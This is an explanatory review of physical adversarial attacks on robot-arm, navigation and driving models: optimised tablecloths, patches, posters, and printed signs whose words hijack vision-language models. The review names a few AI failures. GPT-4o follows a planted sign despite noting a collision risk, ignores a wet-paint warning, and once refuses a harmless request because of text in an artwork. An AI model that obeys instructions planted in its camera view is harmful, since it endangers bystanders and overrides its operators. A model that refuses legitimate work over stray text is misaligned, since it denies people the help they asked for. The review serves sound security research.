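### A tablecloth made on one model

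A plate or bowl takes up little of the camera picture, and the attacker has to alter one that the arm will handle. Liu and colleagues put their pattern on a tablecloth instead, which covers more of the picture and can stay in place while the tasks and objects change. They made the pattern using OpenVLA-OFT, without the weights or outputs of π0 or π0.5, and then tested it on those two models.

Their feature-space objective measures how far the patterned cloth moves the surrogate's features from those for a plain beige cloth:

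D = ‖z − z₀‖² / m

Here z is the list of m features for the patterned cloth, taken from the last layer before the model produces a movement, and z₀ is the same list for the plain cloth. The search adjusts a coarse grid of colours to increase D, and penalises strong colour changes and abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels.

As in *Tex3D*, the researchers needed a second drawing program to compute gradients. Its pictures of the plain cloth differed slightly from the simulator's, and this alone shifted the surrogate's features by 16 per cent on average. If z₀ comes from the simulator and z from the second program, the objective measures the pattern's effect d plus this constant difference b. Its size is

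‖d + b‖² = ‖d‖² + 2d · b + ‖b‖²

The cloth is plain at the start, so d is zero, but the middle term already pushes the search in a direction that depends on the difference between the two programs. Liu and colleagues avoided this by using the second program for both pictures, which removes b. With the resulting cloth, π0.5 completed 49.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 61.5 per cent with a cloth made using the mismatched pictures. On π0, the two cloths had almost the same effect.

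They also rotated, mirrored and shifted the pattern at random during the search, a technique called expectation over transformation. A camera on a moving wrist captures only part of the cloth at a time, so the pattern has to work from many partial views. Without this step, π0.5 completed 80.5 per cent of tasks with the cloth in place, and π0 completed 39.75 per cent.

### What the plain and random cloths rule out

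Liu and colleagues tested a single optimised cloth pattern on all 40 LIBERO tasks, with ten starting positions for each. They repeated the tests with no cloth, a plain cloth and three random patterns. The random patterns had the same average and maximum colour change as the optimised one, and nearly the same variation between neighbouring pixels. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

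| Condition | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No cloth | 89.75 | 94.00 |
| Plain cloth | 75.75 | 92.75 |
| Random patterns, average of three | 56.00 | 86.42 |
| Optimised pattern | 13.25 | 49.00 |

π0's success rate fell by 76.5 percentage points between the bare table and the optimised cloth, but only part of that drop came from the optimised pattern. Putting any cloth on the table accounted for 14 points, and giving it a random pattern accounted for another 19.75. Optimising the arrangement of colours accounted for the remaining 42.75 points, or 56 per cent of the total. For π0.5, it accounted for 37.42 of 45 points, or 83 per cent.

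The plain cloth's effect on π0 came mostly from one suite, Long, where it cut success from 79 to 43 per cent. Tasks in this suite have more steps, so an arm has more chances to go wrong. Without the plain cloth for comparison, much of that drop would have looked like an effect of the pattern.

The optimised cloth did more harm than each random cloth in every suite and on both models, by margins too large to be due to chance. This is strong evidence, within the simulator, that the arrangement of colours matters. However, the optimised pattern has long, curved shapes that the random ones lack, and any bold design might have a similar effect. Testing an ordinary tablecloth patterned with large shapes could have shown whether it does.

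The size of the effect also varies between attempts. Liu and colleagues repeated the search from four random starting points and tested the resulting cloths on π0.5. The cloths lowered its success rate by 32.0 to 45.5 percentage points compared with a plain cloth, with an average of 39.6. The 43.75-point drop in the main test is near the top of that range.

### What the wrist camera adds

π0.5 receives pictures from both a fixed camera and a wrist camera. To separate their effects, Liu and colleagues drew every scene twice, once with the plain cloth and once with the optimised one, and chose which version to send from each camera. No real tablecloth could do this. They ran 100 trials per condition on the Object suite.

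| Cameras that showed the optimised cloth | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 98 |
| Fixed camera only | 88 |
| Wrist camera only | 75 |
| Both | 34 |

The pattern caused a drop of 23 points when it appeared only in the wrist camera's view and 10 points when it appeared only in the fixed camera's view. When it appeared in both, the drop was 64 points, well above the 33 expected if the two effects simply added up. In 38 trials, the arm succeeded when either camera alone showed the pattern and failed when both did. A plausible explanation is that the model can often use one unaffected view to correct the other.

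The wrist camera probably matters more because the cloth fills more of its picture. In this suite, where the objects stand on the floor, the cloth filled about 34 per cent of the wrist camera's picture and 12 per cent of the fixed camera's. In the Spatial suite's tabletop tasks, the cloth filled about twice as much of the fixed camera's picture, so that camera may contribute more there.

The attacks had effects besides making the arm miss. In one trial, π0.5 had to put ketchup in a basket but put a milk carton there instead. In another, it completed the task in 348 steps rather than 92. The slower run still counts as a success, although a robot that takes almost four times as long could be a problem in a factory.

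### A different encoder and a second look at rival attacks

Liu and colleagues also tested the cloth on X-VLA, whose image encoder is unrelated to SigLIP and DINOv2. In LIBERO, X-VLA completed 97.65 per cent of tasks with the plain cloth, 97.20 per cent with a random one and 91.40 per cent with the one optimised on another model. A cloth made using X-VLA's own weights had a much larger effect, reducing the completion rate to 20.75 per cent.

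This result fits the idea that shared encoders help patterns transfer, but doesn't prove it, because X-VLA also differs from the other models in its training and design. Its different encoder also did not always protect it. In RoboTwin 2.0, another simulator, X-VLA controlled two arms and had to adjust the position of a bottle. It succeeded in 85 per cent of trials with no cloth, 53 per cent with a plain cloth, 46 and 55 per cent with two random ones, and 14 per cent with the same optimised cloth. A model that already struggles with a plain tablecloth may be easier to disrupt with a pattern.

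The researchers then retested earlier attacks, using random patches as controls. Random patches lowered π0's task completion from 89.75 to 72.5 per cent, and Lu and colleagues' patch lowered it to 63.25 per cent. π0.5 completed 86.5 per cent of tasks with random patches and 83.5 per cent with Lu and colleagues' patch. The comparison isn't exact, because the random patches were somewhat larger and differed between the two cameras.

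The same objective was much more effective on a tablecloth. After Liu and colleagues adapted it to their cloth and surrogate, π0 completed 25.25 per cent of tasks and π0.5 completed 64.25 per cent. With a third method, EDPA, also adapted to the cloth, the rates were 14.25 and 57.00 per cent, making it almost as effective as RefCloth on π0. Where the attacker can put a pattern and how much of it the cameras see may matter as much as the formula used to make it.

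A bowl made with the *Tex3D* method had almost no effect in these tests. π0 succeeded in 148 of 160 trials with the original bowl and 151 of 160 with the altered one, and π0.5 succeeded in 159 and 158. This casts doubt on the transfer rates Chen and colleagues reported, although the two teams used different copies of the target models, and Liu and colleagues made their bowl using OpenVLA-OFT rather than OpenVLA. Liu and colleagues were also comparing a rival's method with their own, so a test by a third group would be more convincing.

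### A patch that hides furniture from a household robot

An earlier attack on household navigation needed more access than the tablecloth attack and had a smaller effect. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024) simulated a robot that has to find an object, such as a television or a sofa, in an unfamiliar home. The robot used a separate detector, Mask R-CNN, to recognise objects and other software to plan its route, rather than a vision-language-action model.

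The researchers had the detector's weights, so this was a white-box attack. They placed a partly transparent patch on the object the robot was looking for and optimised the patch across 20 viewpoints around it. They adjusted the colours first and then the transparency, to make the patch less noticeable.

On average, success fell from 94.85 to 72.46 per cent. This is a drop of 22.39 percentage points, or just under a quarter of the original rate, though the paper describes it as a reduction of 22.39 per cent. Success fell from 100 to 60 per cent for televisions but did not change for beds. Each object type was tested in only one home, so differences between objects may reflect the particular rooms.

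The number of trials is also uncertain. The paper describes 100 for each type of object, but results such as 93.75 and 78.57 per cent are impossible with 100 trials. They would fit 16 and 14 trials, which suggests that 100 was the total for all six types.

From new viewpoints, the detector missed the television 98.35 per cent of the time with the patch, 29.75 per cent with a random patch and 19.01 per cent with no patch. The robot still found the television in 60 per cent of navigation trials. As with stop signs, an object hidden in most images can still be detected at some point during an approach.

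The tablecloth stayed in view while the arm worked and could disturb each new movement, which may be one reason for its larger effect. It did not have to hide anything. The tasks, models and simulators differ too much for a direct comparison of the success rates.

### Tests on real arms

Only two of these teams reported tests with a real robot. Lu and colleagues ran three tasks, grasping, placing and manipulating objects, three times each with their patch in view in different positions. All nine runs failed. Even if the runs were independent, nine failures are compatible with a true failure rate as low as about 72 per cent.

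The larger problem is that Lu and colleagues report no control runs with an ordinary patch of the same size. They show successful runs without the patch, but some of the failures might have come from having any unfamiliar object in view. They describe the test as a black-box attack but name neither the robot nor the model that controlled it, so readers can't tell how closely the target was related to the surrogate.

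Chen and colleagues ran a much larger hardware test for *Tex3D*. They used a Franka Emika Panda, a commercially available research arm, with a single camera and 3D-printed objects, and ran each task 100 times. The altered objects caused failures in about 67 per cent of trials, even when the researchers moved them from their expected positions. Flat patches caused failures in 41 to 51 per cent of trials, or 50 to 57 per cent when the researchers accounted for changes in view during the search.

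This is good evidence that a printed surface pattern can disrupt a real arm and that it is less affected by changes of position than a flat patch is. But the main paper gives no failure rate for ordinary printed objects in this test. It also doesn't name the model that controlled the arm, so the result isn't evidence that the pattern transfers to an unfamiliar model.

Liu and colleagues have not printed their tablecloth, and they leave real lighting, wrinkled fabric and camera differences to future work. The navigation patch has also been tested only in simulation. None of the papers covered here tested a robot sold with its maker's own vision-language-action model or navigation software.

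## Signs and patterns in front of vision-language models that drive or plan

The robot-arm models in the previous tests output movements directly. Other machines use a general vision-language model for planning. The model takes pictures and a written question, such as what a car should do next, and answers in words, which separate software turns into a command. An attacker can try to mislead such a model with a pattern developed using other models. Printing words on a sign can also work, because the model reads text in the picture and may follow it as an instruction. A conventional sign detector looks for a fixed set of road signs, so it would ignore most such text.

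### Twelve methods on 13 models

*REDPHYS* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) compared 12 attack methods on 13 vision-language models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and several versions of Qwen. It used 832 test cases, each with one image and a question about a subject such as driving, grasping or physics. These were no-access attacks. The researchers prepared each attack once, without querying the target models, and then tested it on all 13. They made every change digitally.

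Most of the methods that alter the image used versions of CLIP as surrogates. CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with captions, and many vision-language models process images with CLIP or a similar network. For each case, the researchers used one model to choose a plausible wrong answer and another to draw a picture in which that answer would be right. Most of the attacks then changed the original image to bring its CLIP features closer to those of the drawn picture.

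Lou and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a successful attack. The models got 32.9 per cent of answers wrong on unaltered images, so an attack with no effect would also have a success rate of about 32.9 per cent. The table gives the average for eight conditions.

| Method | What it changes | Wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | Nothing | 32.9 |
| PhysPatch | Faint changes in one region | 33.0 |
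| ImageMix | Visible blend with the drawn picture | 44.8 |
| FOA-Attack | Faint changes across the image | 48.1 |
| FigStep | Words in a second image | 49.4 |
| AnyAttack | Faint changes across the image | 49.9 |
| Chain-of-Attack | Faint changes across the image | 54.6 |
| PromptInject | Words added to the typed question | 64.8 |

Chain-of-Attack was the strongest method that altered the image, raising the error rate by 21.7 percentage points. At each step, it generates a new caption for the altered image and combines the features of the image and caption, so the search changes the picture's apparent description as well as its appearance.

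ImageMix blends 30 per cent of the drawn picture with 70 per cent of the original, without optimisation. It raised the error rate by 11.9 points, just over half the increase from the best optimised method, although people can easily see the blend.

An attack can also cause a wrong answer other than the one the attacker wanted. In a separate test on one Qwen model with 400 cases, Chain-of-Attack caused more errors than FOA-Attack (55.2 against 49.5 per cent), but FOA-Attack raised the rate of the intended wrong answer by more (19.1 points against 15.9). Reviewers judged that acting on the intended answer would be unsafe in 73.8 per cent of the driving cases and 36.7 per cent of the robot manipulation cases.

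### A patch that has to fit on an object

Most of these methods change the whole picture, which an attacker who alters objects can't do. PhysPatch, the only method that limited its changes to a region where someone could plausibly place a patch, had almost no effect. For 12 of the 13 models, the error rate under PhysPatch was within one percentage point of the rate without an attack.

This is good evidence that the whole-image results are a poor guide to altered objects. It is weaker evidence about printed patches, because Lou and colleagues limited PhysPatch's strength as well as its area. The patch could change each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255, whereas a real sticker can be any colour the printer can produce. The test shows that a faint, local change did not transfer, but not how well a bold patch of the same size would have transferred.

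*PhysPatch* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, had reported much higher success rates with the same limit of 16 and a patch covering about 1 per cent of the image. The researchers tried to make models report a stop sign in 992 driving scenes that had none. They asked each model to describe the object most likely to influence the car's next decision, and GPT-4o scored how closely the answer matched a description of a stop sign. A score above 0.5 out of 1 counted as a success. The attack succeeded on 40.3 per cent of images with GPT-4o, 26.1 per cent with GPT-4.1 and 14.5 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4, compared with zero for all three without a patch.

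This measure has a cleaner baseline than the one in REDPHYS, since a model is unlikely to mention a stop sign that isn't there. But the question suits the attack, because it asks about objects like stop signs. Only 65 of the 832 cases in REDPHYS concern driving, and many of the others involve questions such as whether a robot has completed its task. A small patch that adds an object to a model's description may not change its answer to such a question. The two teams also tested different models, so the results don't contradict each other.

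Guo and colleagues also asked models to choose between braking, accelerating, turning and going straight. They counted an attack as successful only if the model acted because of the imaginary stop sign. The attack succeeded 37.4 per cent of the time against GPT-4o and 10.3 per cent of the time against Qwen2.5-VL-max. In both tests they fitted a separate patch to each image, which an attacker facing a moving car would not be able to do.

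They then printed patches for ten real scenes, photographed them with a phone and showed the photographs to four models. The attack worked in one to three of the ten scenes, depending on the model, compared with two to five for the digital versions. Across all four models, successes fell from 15 to 8 out of 40. This is some evidence that the method can work with printed patches, but too little to estimate how often.

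In a digital test on 100 images, Guo and colleagues found that allowing stronger colours helped only modestly. Raising the colour limit from 16 to 64 increased success on GPT-4o from 36 to 41 per cent. Enlarging the patch by about half, to 150 pixels square, raised it to 42 per cent.

### Visible posters in a driving simulator

*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) reports much stronger transfer with visible patterns. In simulation, the researchers placed posters on a bus shelter and a roadside billboard, and tested them on three models built for driving: Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. One poster was meant to stop the model from braking for a pedestrian, and the other to make it steer towards a barrier. The researchers made the patterns by querying a model repeatedly, without access to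 its weights.

Posters made for one model kept 73 to 91 per cent of their effect on another. This figure is the success rate on the other model divided by the success rate on the model the poster was made for. In a separate measure, posters shifted the model's answer in the intended direction in 78.5 to 89.1 per cent of frames on the model they were made for, and in 64.7 to 79.4 per cent on the others.

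Size alone can't explain why these posters did so much better than PhysPatch. When the car had to decide whether to brake, the bus-shelter poster was 5 to 7 per cent as wide as the camera picture, so a square poster would have filled less than 1 per cent of the picture. The free choice of colours may have helped, and the target models may have been easier to disrupt. Guo and colleagues had left Dolphins out of their own tests because they considered it overfitted to particular scenes and data.

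Letting a model examine parts of a picture more closely can make it easier to fool. Lou and colleagues tested agents that could zoom in or run other image tools before answering, including Visual Sketchpad, which writes code to crop and analyse the picture. When attacked with PhysPatch or one of two whole-image methods, Visual Sketchpad had an error rate up to 8 points higher than the same model without tools, because zooming in brought the altered area back into view.

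### Signs written for the model to read

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used words instead of a pattern in *CHAI*, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI". They attacked two general models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight InternVL2.5 8B, in several roles. In one, the model chose a roof for a drone's emergency landing. In another, it answered questions from DriveLM, a driving system that asks a model about pictures from six cameras and then has it choose an action. In a third, it helped a drone find a police car.

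The design has two stages. First, a language model proposes short phrases, sees which ones change the target model's answer, and uses this feedback to propose more. This gives a list of up to ten phrases. A second search then chooses a phrase together with the colours of the sign. It tries a batch of designs, keeps the best, and draws the next batch mostly from similar ones. The goal is a single sign that works in many pictures of the scene:

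maximise over π: Σ 1[f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ]

Here π is the design of the sign, g adds the sign to picture Iᵢ, and f is the model's answer given the altered picture and its standing instructions p. The bracket equals 1 if the answer is yᵢ, the wrong answer the attacker wants, and 0 otherwise.

To design a sign, the attacker must be able to query the target model and must know its task and standing instructions. Once the sign is made, the attacker needs no further access and only has to put it where the camera can see it. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* states that the attack needs no access to the target system's software, which is true of using the sign but leaves out the queries needed to design it. The headline also goes further than the experiments, which did not include a production car.

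The table shows how often, in per cent, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer. For the first three rows, the researchers digitally added the signs to pictures they had not used to design the signs. The last two rows come from photographs taken by a small robotic vehicle with a printed sign in view.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
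| Drone landing | 0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Driving | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Finding a police car | 0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| Robotic vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Robotic vehicle, sign to one side | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

GPT-4o's results were almost the same on the pictures used for design, at 72.8 per cent for landing and 81.8 per cent for driving. The evidence for InternVL is weaker, especially in driving, where the sign added only 18 points and the results varied widely.

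In the robotic vehicle test, another vehicle blocked the way, so the robotic vehicle should have stopped, but the sign told it to go ahead. GPT-4o's written reasoning included the danger of a collision, but its decision was still to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe. Burbano and colleagues also ran the landing task in a closed loop in a flight simulator. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed on the other roof in 92 per cent of runs when a sign there declared that roof safe.

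Signs designed for one exact view were, as usual, less effective on others. Against GPT-4o in the landing task, they succeeded on 84.4 per cent of the pictures they were made for but on only 48.4 per cent of new ones.

### The words mattered more than the colours

The robot test compared a sign with no sign, so it can't separate the meaning of the words from the effect of having a sign there. Another experiment by Burbano and colleagues separates them better. It kept the search for colours but used poorly chosen words from an earlier method. Success against GPT-4o fell to 6.3 per cent in the landing task and to zero in the police-car task, which is strong evidence that these signs worked through the meaning of their words.

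Colours still made some difference. In one example, DriveLM stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to proceed, but proceeded when the same word appeared in other colours. For landing, plain black-and-white signs using the phrases on the researchers' list succeeded 25.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.8 per cent for the full method. Part of that gain may come from picking the best phrase on the list. For the police car, plain signs already succeeded 86.5 per cent of the time.

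Burbano and colleagues also tried a conventional pixel pattern, or patch, in the landing task, using the weights of a third model, LLaVA-v1.6. A patch covering 5.5 per cent of the picture raised the success rate from 0 to 10 per cent, and one covering 64 per cent raised it to 40 per cent. They conclude that patches are poorly suited to this task. Text did better in this comparison, but the team tried only one way of making a patch, and tested it on a different model from the models used to test the signs.

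### Why words can carry over between models

A pixel pattern depends on how the surrogate turns fine detail into features, and another model may do this differently. An attacker doesn't need a surrogate to know that a model can read a sign, because developers train all these models to read text for users who want help with menus, forms and street signs. Letters also stay clearer on camera than fine texture does, because people need to be able to read them from a distance and in poor light.

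The weakness appeared early in CLIP. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of attacks on household robots, reports that CLIP would classify an object as whatever was written on a handwritten label attached to it. Later work traced the effect to particular parts of CLIP's image encoder and found it in models of different sizes. In a test of 99 vision-language models, misleading text in real photographs lowered accuracy by 26 per cent on average.

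For the same reason, a model that reads better may be easier to mislead. Burbano and colleagues say this is probably why signs worked more reliably on GPT-4o than on InternVL in new pictures. If they are right, making models better at reading text won't remove the weakness, whereas a pixel pattern can stop working whenever a developer changes the image encoder.

However, their own results don't show that a sign designed for one model works on another. They use "transfer" to mean that a sign works in new pictures, and they designed the printed signs for GPT-4o and InternVL separately. Showing each model the other's sign would have tested this directly.

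*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a no-access attack. The attacker may know the model's name but can't query the deployed system and doesn't know what its user has asked. The team chose phrases beforehand that vision-language models reliably recognised and followed, then looked for places in the scene likely to attract a model's attention. In simulation, the attack succeeded 70 to 98 per cent of the time across ten models. On a real ground vehicle with a camera, it succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time despite changes in distance, lighting and blur.

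Models differ more in whether they obey a sign than in whether they can read it. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) reports that typed malicious instructions worked about five times as well as instructions in an image on GPT-4o, and about twice as well on Claude. On Qwen3-VL and Mistral, the two forms worked about equally well. Ling and colleagues found that models were more likely to follow a command that used the name they had been given, so a sign's wording can matter even when every model can read it.

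The REDPHYS results only partly support the case for text. FigStep's words caused fewer errors on average than Chain-of-Attack's pixel changes, 49.4 against 54.6 per cent, so text is not always the stronger attack on a digital image. But Chain-of-Attack needs control of the whole image, which an attacker with a poster doesn't have. FigStep also differs from a sign in the scene, because it supplied its words as a separate image. PromptInject, the most effective method, changed the typed question, so it has no equivalent among altered objects.

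In the 400-case test on one Qwen model, Lou and colleagues also rotated the altered images, resized them and changed their brightness. FigStep kept 99 per cent of its ability to produce the intended answer and FOA-Attack kept 71 per cent, which fits the idea that words survive such changes better than pixel patterns do. But Chain-of-Attack became slightly more effective, so these changes don't weaken every pixel pattern.

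### Whether a legible sign is an adversarial example

A sign that labels a crowded roof as safe is an adversarial example if judged by the final decision, because the model makes the wrong choice, whereas a person would read the sign, notice the crowd and land somewhere else.

It fits the definition less well when judged by perception. GPT-4o read the sign correctly and recognised the obstacle in front of the vehicle, but gave the sign more weight than the rest of the scene. Burbano and colleagues class their method as indirect prompt injection, the security term for planting instructions in material that a model will process. They distinguish it from adversarial patches because people can read the text. By contrast, the DiffSign posters fooled sign detectors but not most people.

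Some signs might deceive people too. To mislead the drone looking for a police car, Burbano and colleagues put the name of the police force on a civilian car. This is closer to an ordinary disguise, because a person searching from the air might make the same mistake. Burbano and colleagues also showed that GPT-4o would follow signs in Chinese or Spanish, which many bystanders in an English-speaking city could see but not understand.

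Text poses a problem that a meaningless pattern does not, because a machine sometimes needs to act on what it reads. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes two trials in which GPT-4o planned the movements of a real robot arm. In one, GPT-4o ignored a handwritten warning that a toy's paint was still wet and directed the arm to move the toy. In the other, it refused a harmless request because of the words in a nearby artwork.

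## Why some patterns carry over to unseen models and cameras and others do not

The table gathers eight tests from earlier sections in which the model, the camera or both differed from those used to make the pattern.

| Pattern | Made on | What changed | What counted as a success | Success rate | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photographs, fast method, 2016 | Inception v3 | Camera | An image that fooled the model as a file still did so from a photograph | 87.5% | Up to 102 images |
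| Camera-Agnostic Patch | YOLOv5 | Camera | The detector missed the person carrying it | 95.8% | 120 photographs |
| ShapeShifter stop sign, person design | Faster R-CNN | Model | The detector reported no stop sign | 42.9% | 105 tests |
| UPA-RFAS robot patch | OpenVLA | Model | The arm failed its task | 94% on OpenVLA-OFT, 14% on π0 (2% and 8% with no patch) | 400 runs each |
| RefCloth tablecloth | OpenVLA-OFT | Model | The arm failed its task | 87% on π0, 51% on π0.5 (44% and 14% with random patterns) | 400 runs each |
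| Hiding signs on four cars | YOLO v5 or Faster R-CNN | Both | The car's display did not show the sign | 6.7% | 90 drives |
| DiffSign posters | YOLO v5 | Both | The car's display showed a false sign | 97% | 10 drives per scenario |
| FlyTrap umbrella, standing figure | MixFormer | Both | The drone came within half a metre | 14 of 20 on two small drones, 0 of 10 on a larger one | 30 flights |

The success rates can't be ranked because a trial is a single photograph in some rows and a whole drive, flight or task in others. When only the camera changed, the best designs lost little of their effect, but subtler alterations could lose most of it, as the least-likely-class images did in 2016. Changing the model had a less predictable effect. The same robot patch made one model fail almost every task and barely affected another.

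The two designs that fooled unseen commercial products, the DiffSign posters and the FlyTrap umbrella, both resembled the machine's target. The signs that failed on most of the cars were meant to keep a real object from being detected, which is harder. Resemblance alone was not enough, because DiffSign pictures rarely worked in simulation unless the researchers had also optimised them on YOLO v5.

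How well a pattern worked on the model it was made for did not reliably predict how well it would transfer. The least-likely-class method, ShapeShifter's third design and FlyTrap's progressive patterns were each the best or joint best on their original model but transferred worst.

### Fragile features that several models learn

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that patterns transfer because different models learn the same useful but fragile cues from their training data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

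E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the attacker has made the worst permitted change δ:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose a faint texture's average agreement with the correct label is 0.6, and an attacker can lower it by 0.9, to −0.3. The texture helps a model classify ordinary images but points to the wrong class under attack. The model learns it anyway, because ordinary training favors any cue that improves accuracy.

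To test whether such cues exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered training images slightly so that a standard network gave each one a chosen wrong label. They then trained a new network on the altered images, using those wrong labels. The training set looked entirely mislabelled to a person, but the new network still correctly classified 63.3 per cent of unaltered test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Guessing would give 10 per cent, and training on the original images gave 95.3 per cent.

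In a stricter version, all images of a given class received the same wrong label, so a model relying on the visible content would consistently learn the wrong answer. Accuracy on the ordinary test images was still 43.7 per cent, which is strong evidence that the small changes carried real information about the classes.

The evidence on transfer is less direct. Ilyas and colleagues made relabelled images with one network, ResNet-50, and trained five other architectures on them. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images. That fits the theory, but the study tested only five architectures and used image files rather than physical objects. Ilyas and colleagues also cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that don't transfer and found that a network couldn't learn to classify from them, so some attacks exploit quirks of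 a single model.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) qualifies the theory by arguing that fragile features rest on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones. It reports that this relationship can help an attacker make changes that cause unseen models to give the wrong label the attacker chose. This could help explain the results with the posters and the umbrella, whose patterns contained recognisable parts of a sign or a person, but the physical tests did not measure which features the products used.

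### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

A second explanation concerns the boundaries at which models switch from one label to another. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many independent changes to an image would fool a model. An attacker needn't follow the gradient exactly. If a change must keep at least a fraction α of the gradient's effect, up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions qualify, or 25 when α = 0.2.

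On handwritten digits, an average of 44 such directions fooled one simple network, and 25 of these also fooled a second. With two convolutional networks, an average of 15 directions fooled the first, and 2 of these also fooled the second. Two models can therefore share many weaknesses or very few, even on an easy task.

They also measured the distance between the models' decision boundaries. On average, a change had to be of size 1.64 to fool their undefended network. A second network's boundary was only 0.32 closer or farther away, and the attack used changes of size 5. Most changes that crossed the first boundary therefore went far enough to cross the second.

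This helps explain why stronger changes often transfer better, as Szegedy and colleagues found on digits in 2013. It also gives bold physical patterns an advantage over faint ones. But stronger colours helped only a little in the PhysPatch tests, which suggests that strength has limits.

Tramèr and colleagues also built a case where transfer failed. They trained two types of model to tell 3s from 7s, and adversarial examples transferred between them more than 60 per cent of the time. They then added a two-pixel clue that only one type could use. Each model was still easy to fool, but adversarial examples made for one no longer fooled the other. So two accurate models can have entirely different weaknesses if they rely on different cues.

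Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, identify three factors: how strongly the target reacts to small changes, how well its gradient lines up with the surrogate's, and how irregular the surrogate's error is as the input changes. For a small change of size ε along the surrogate's gradient, the first two combine in a simple approximation:

rise in the target's error ≈ ε · G · cos θ

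G is the length of the target's gradient, and θ is the angle between the two gradients. If a change made with the target's own gradient would raise the error by 10 units, and cos θ is 0.3, a transferred change of the same size raises it by about 3.

The angle is the same whichever model is the surrogate, so it can't explain transfer that works in only one direction. In *UniTexture*, the robot-arm textures transferred from π0.5 to OpenVLA but not from OpenVLA to π0.5. A larger G for OpenVLA would explain this, and would fit Dai and colleagues' view that OpenVLA is sensitive to almost any change in how objects look.

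The third factor may explain why the best attack on the surrogate can transfer badly. An irregular error surface has narrow peaks, where a precisely tuned pattern fools the surrogate with great confidence, but another model may have no peak in the same place. Demontis and colleagues say that high-confidence examples generally transfer better, which seems to conflict with the 2016 results. Both can be true if transfer depends on a wide margin rather than a high score at one exact point.

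Gradient alignment can also underestimate transfer. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that the gradients of different image classifiers were almost perpendicular, although their decision boundaries lined up well. The formula would predict almost no transfer for a very small change to the image. A larger change can still cross both boundaries, so gradients at the original image are not enough to predict whether a bold patch will transfer.

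### Changes to the image and changes inside the model

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) separates attacks that change a model's input from attacks that change its internal features directly. It considers two networks that compute exactly the same outputs. The first outputs w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the list of features it computes from an image x and w is a list of weights. The second has the same features rotated by a matrix Q, with its weights adjusted to match.

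Any change to the image has the same effect on both networks. If an attacker instead adds δ directly to the features, the first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. For a random rotation and the best possible δ, the average size of the second effect, as a share of the first, is about

√(2 / (πH))

where H is the number of features. With 512 features, that is 3.5 per cent, and it is as likely to push the output the wrong way as the right way.

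This theory doesn't guarantee that every printed patch transfers, even though a patch always changes the image, because real models don't compute identical functions. Gupta and colleagues also argue that in a vision-language model, which attaches an image encoder to a language model, a picture affects the language model much like a change made inside it. Two earlier studies had failed to transfer images designed to make such models answer harmful requests, but Gupta and colleagues succeeded when the models' internal features were closely aligned.

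Robot-arm models have a similar design, and Lu and colleagues derived an alignment bound for them based on the same idea. Their patch's results fit the theory, since it disabled a close relative of OpenVLA but hardly affected π0. But the tablecloth strongly affected π0 as well, so a pattern that fills much of the view may need less alignment.

### Shared encoders, different architectures and retrained models

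Applied to objects in front of a camera, the three theories lead to somewhat different expectations.

| Theory | Shared encoder | Different architecture | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fragile features | Strong transfer | Transfer if both models learn the same cues | Strong transfer if the training data are similar |
| Nearby boundaries and aligned gradients | Strong transfer if the later layers also react alike | Varies from pair to pair | Strong transfer unless the boundary moves farther than the pattern's margin |
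| Input and internal changes | Strong transfer if the features stay aligned | Better for changes that act on the input | Better for changes that act on the input |

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) provides a useful test of shared encoders. It reports attacks on 11 models that find or outline objects in road scenes, using 1,000 images with faint changes across the whole picture. The next table gives the results for changes made using Faster R-CNN with the image encoder ResNet-50, scored by mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy from 0 to 100.

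| Tested model | Encoder | Clean images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 0.2 |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 28.7 | 2.2 |
| Mask R-CNN, which outlines objects | ResNet-50 | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 30.3 | 7.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | Swin-T | 31.8 | 17.0 |

Replacing the later layers, or even changing the task, protected the models much less than replacing the encoder with an unrelated one. All three theories can explain this. But sharing an encoder type did not guarantee strong transfer. Changes made on Mask2Former lowered the score of Faster R-CNN only from 31.8 to 22.4, although both used Swin-T. Chen and colleagues had fine-tuned all the models on the same driving data, so the different encoders evidently did not learn identical weaknesses from it.

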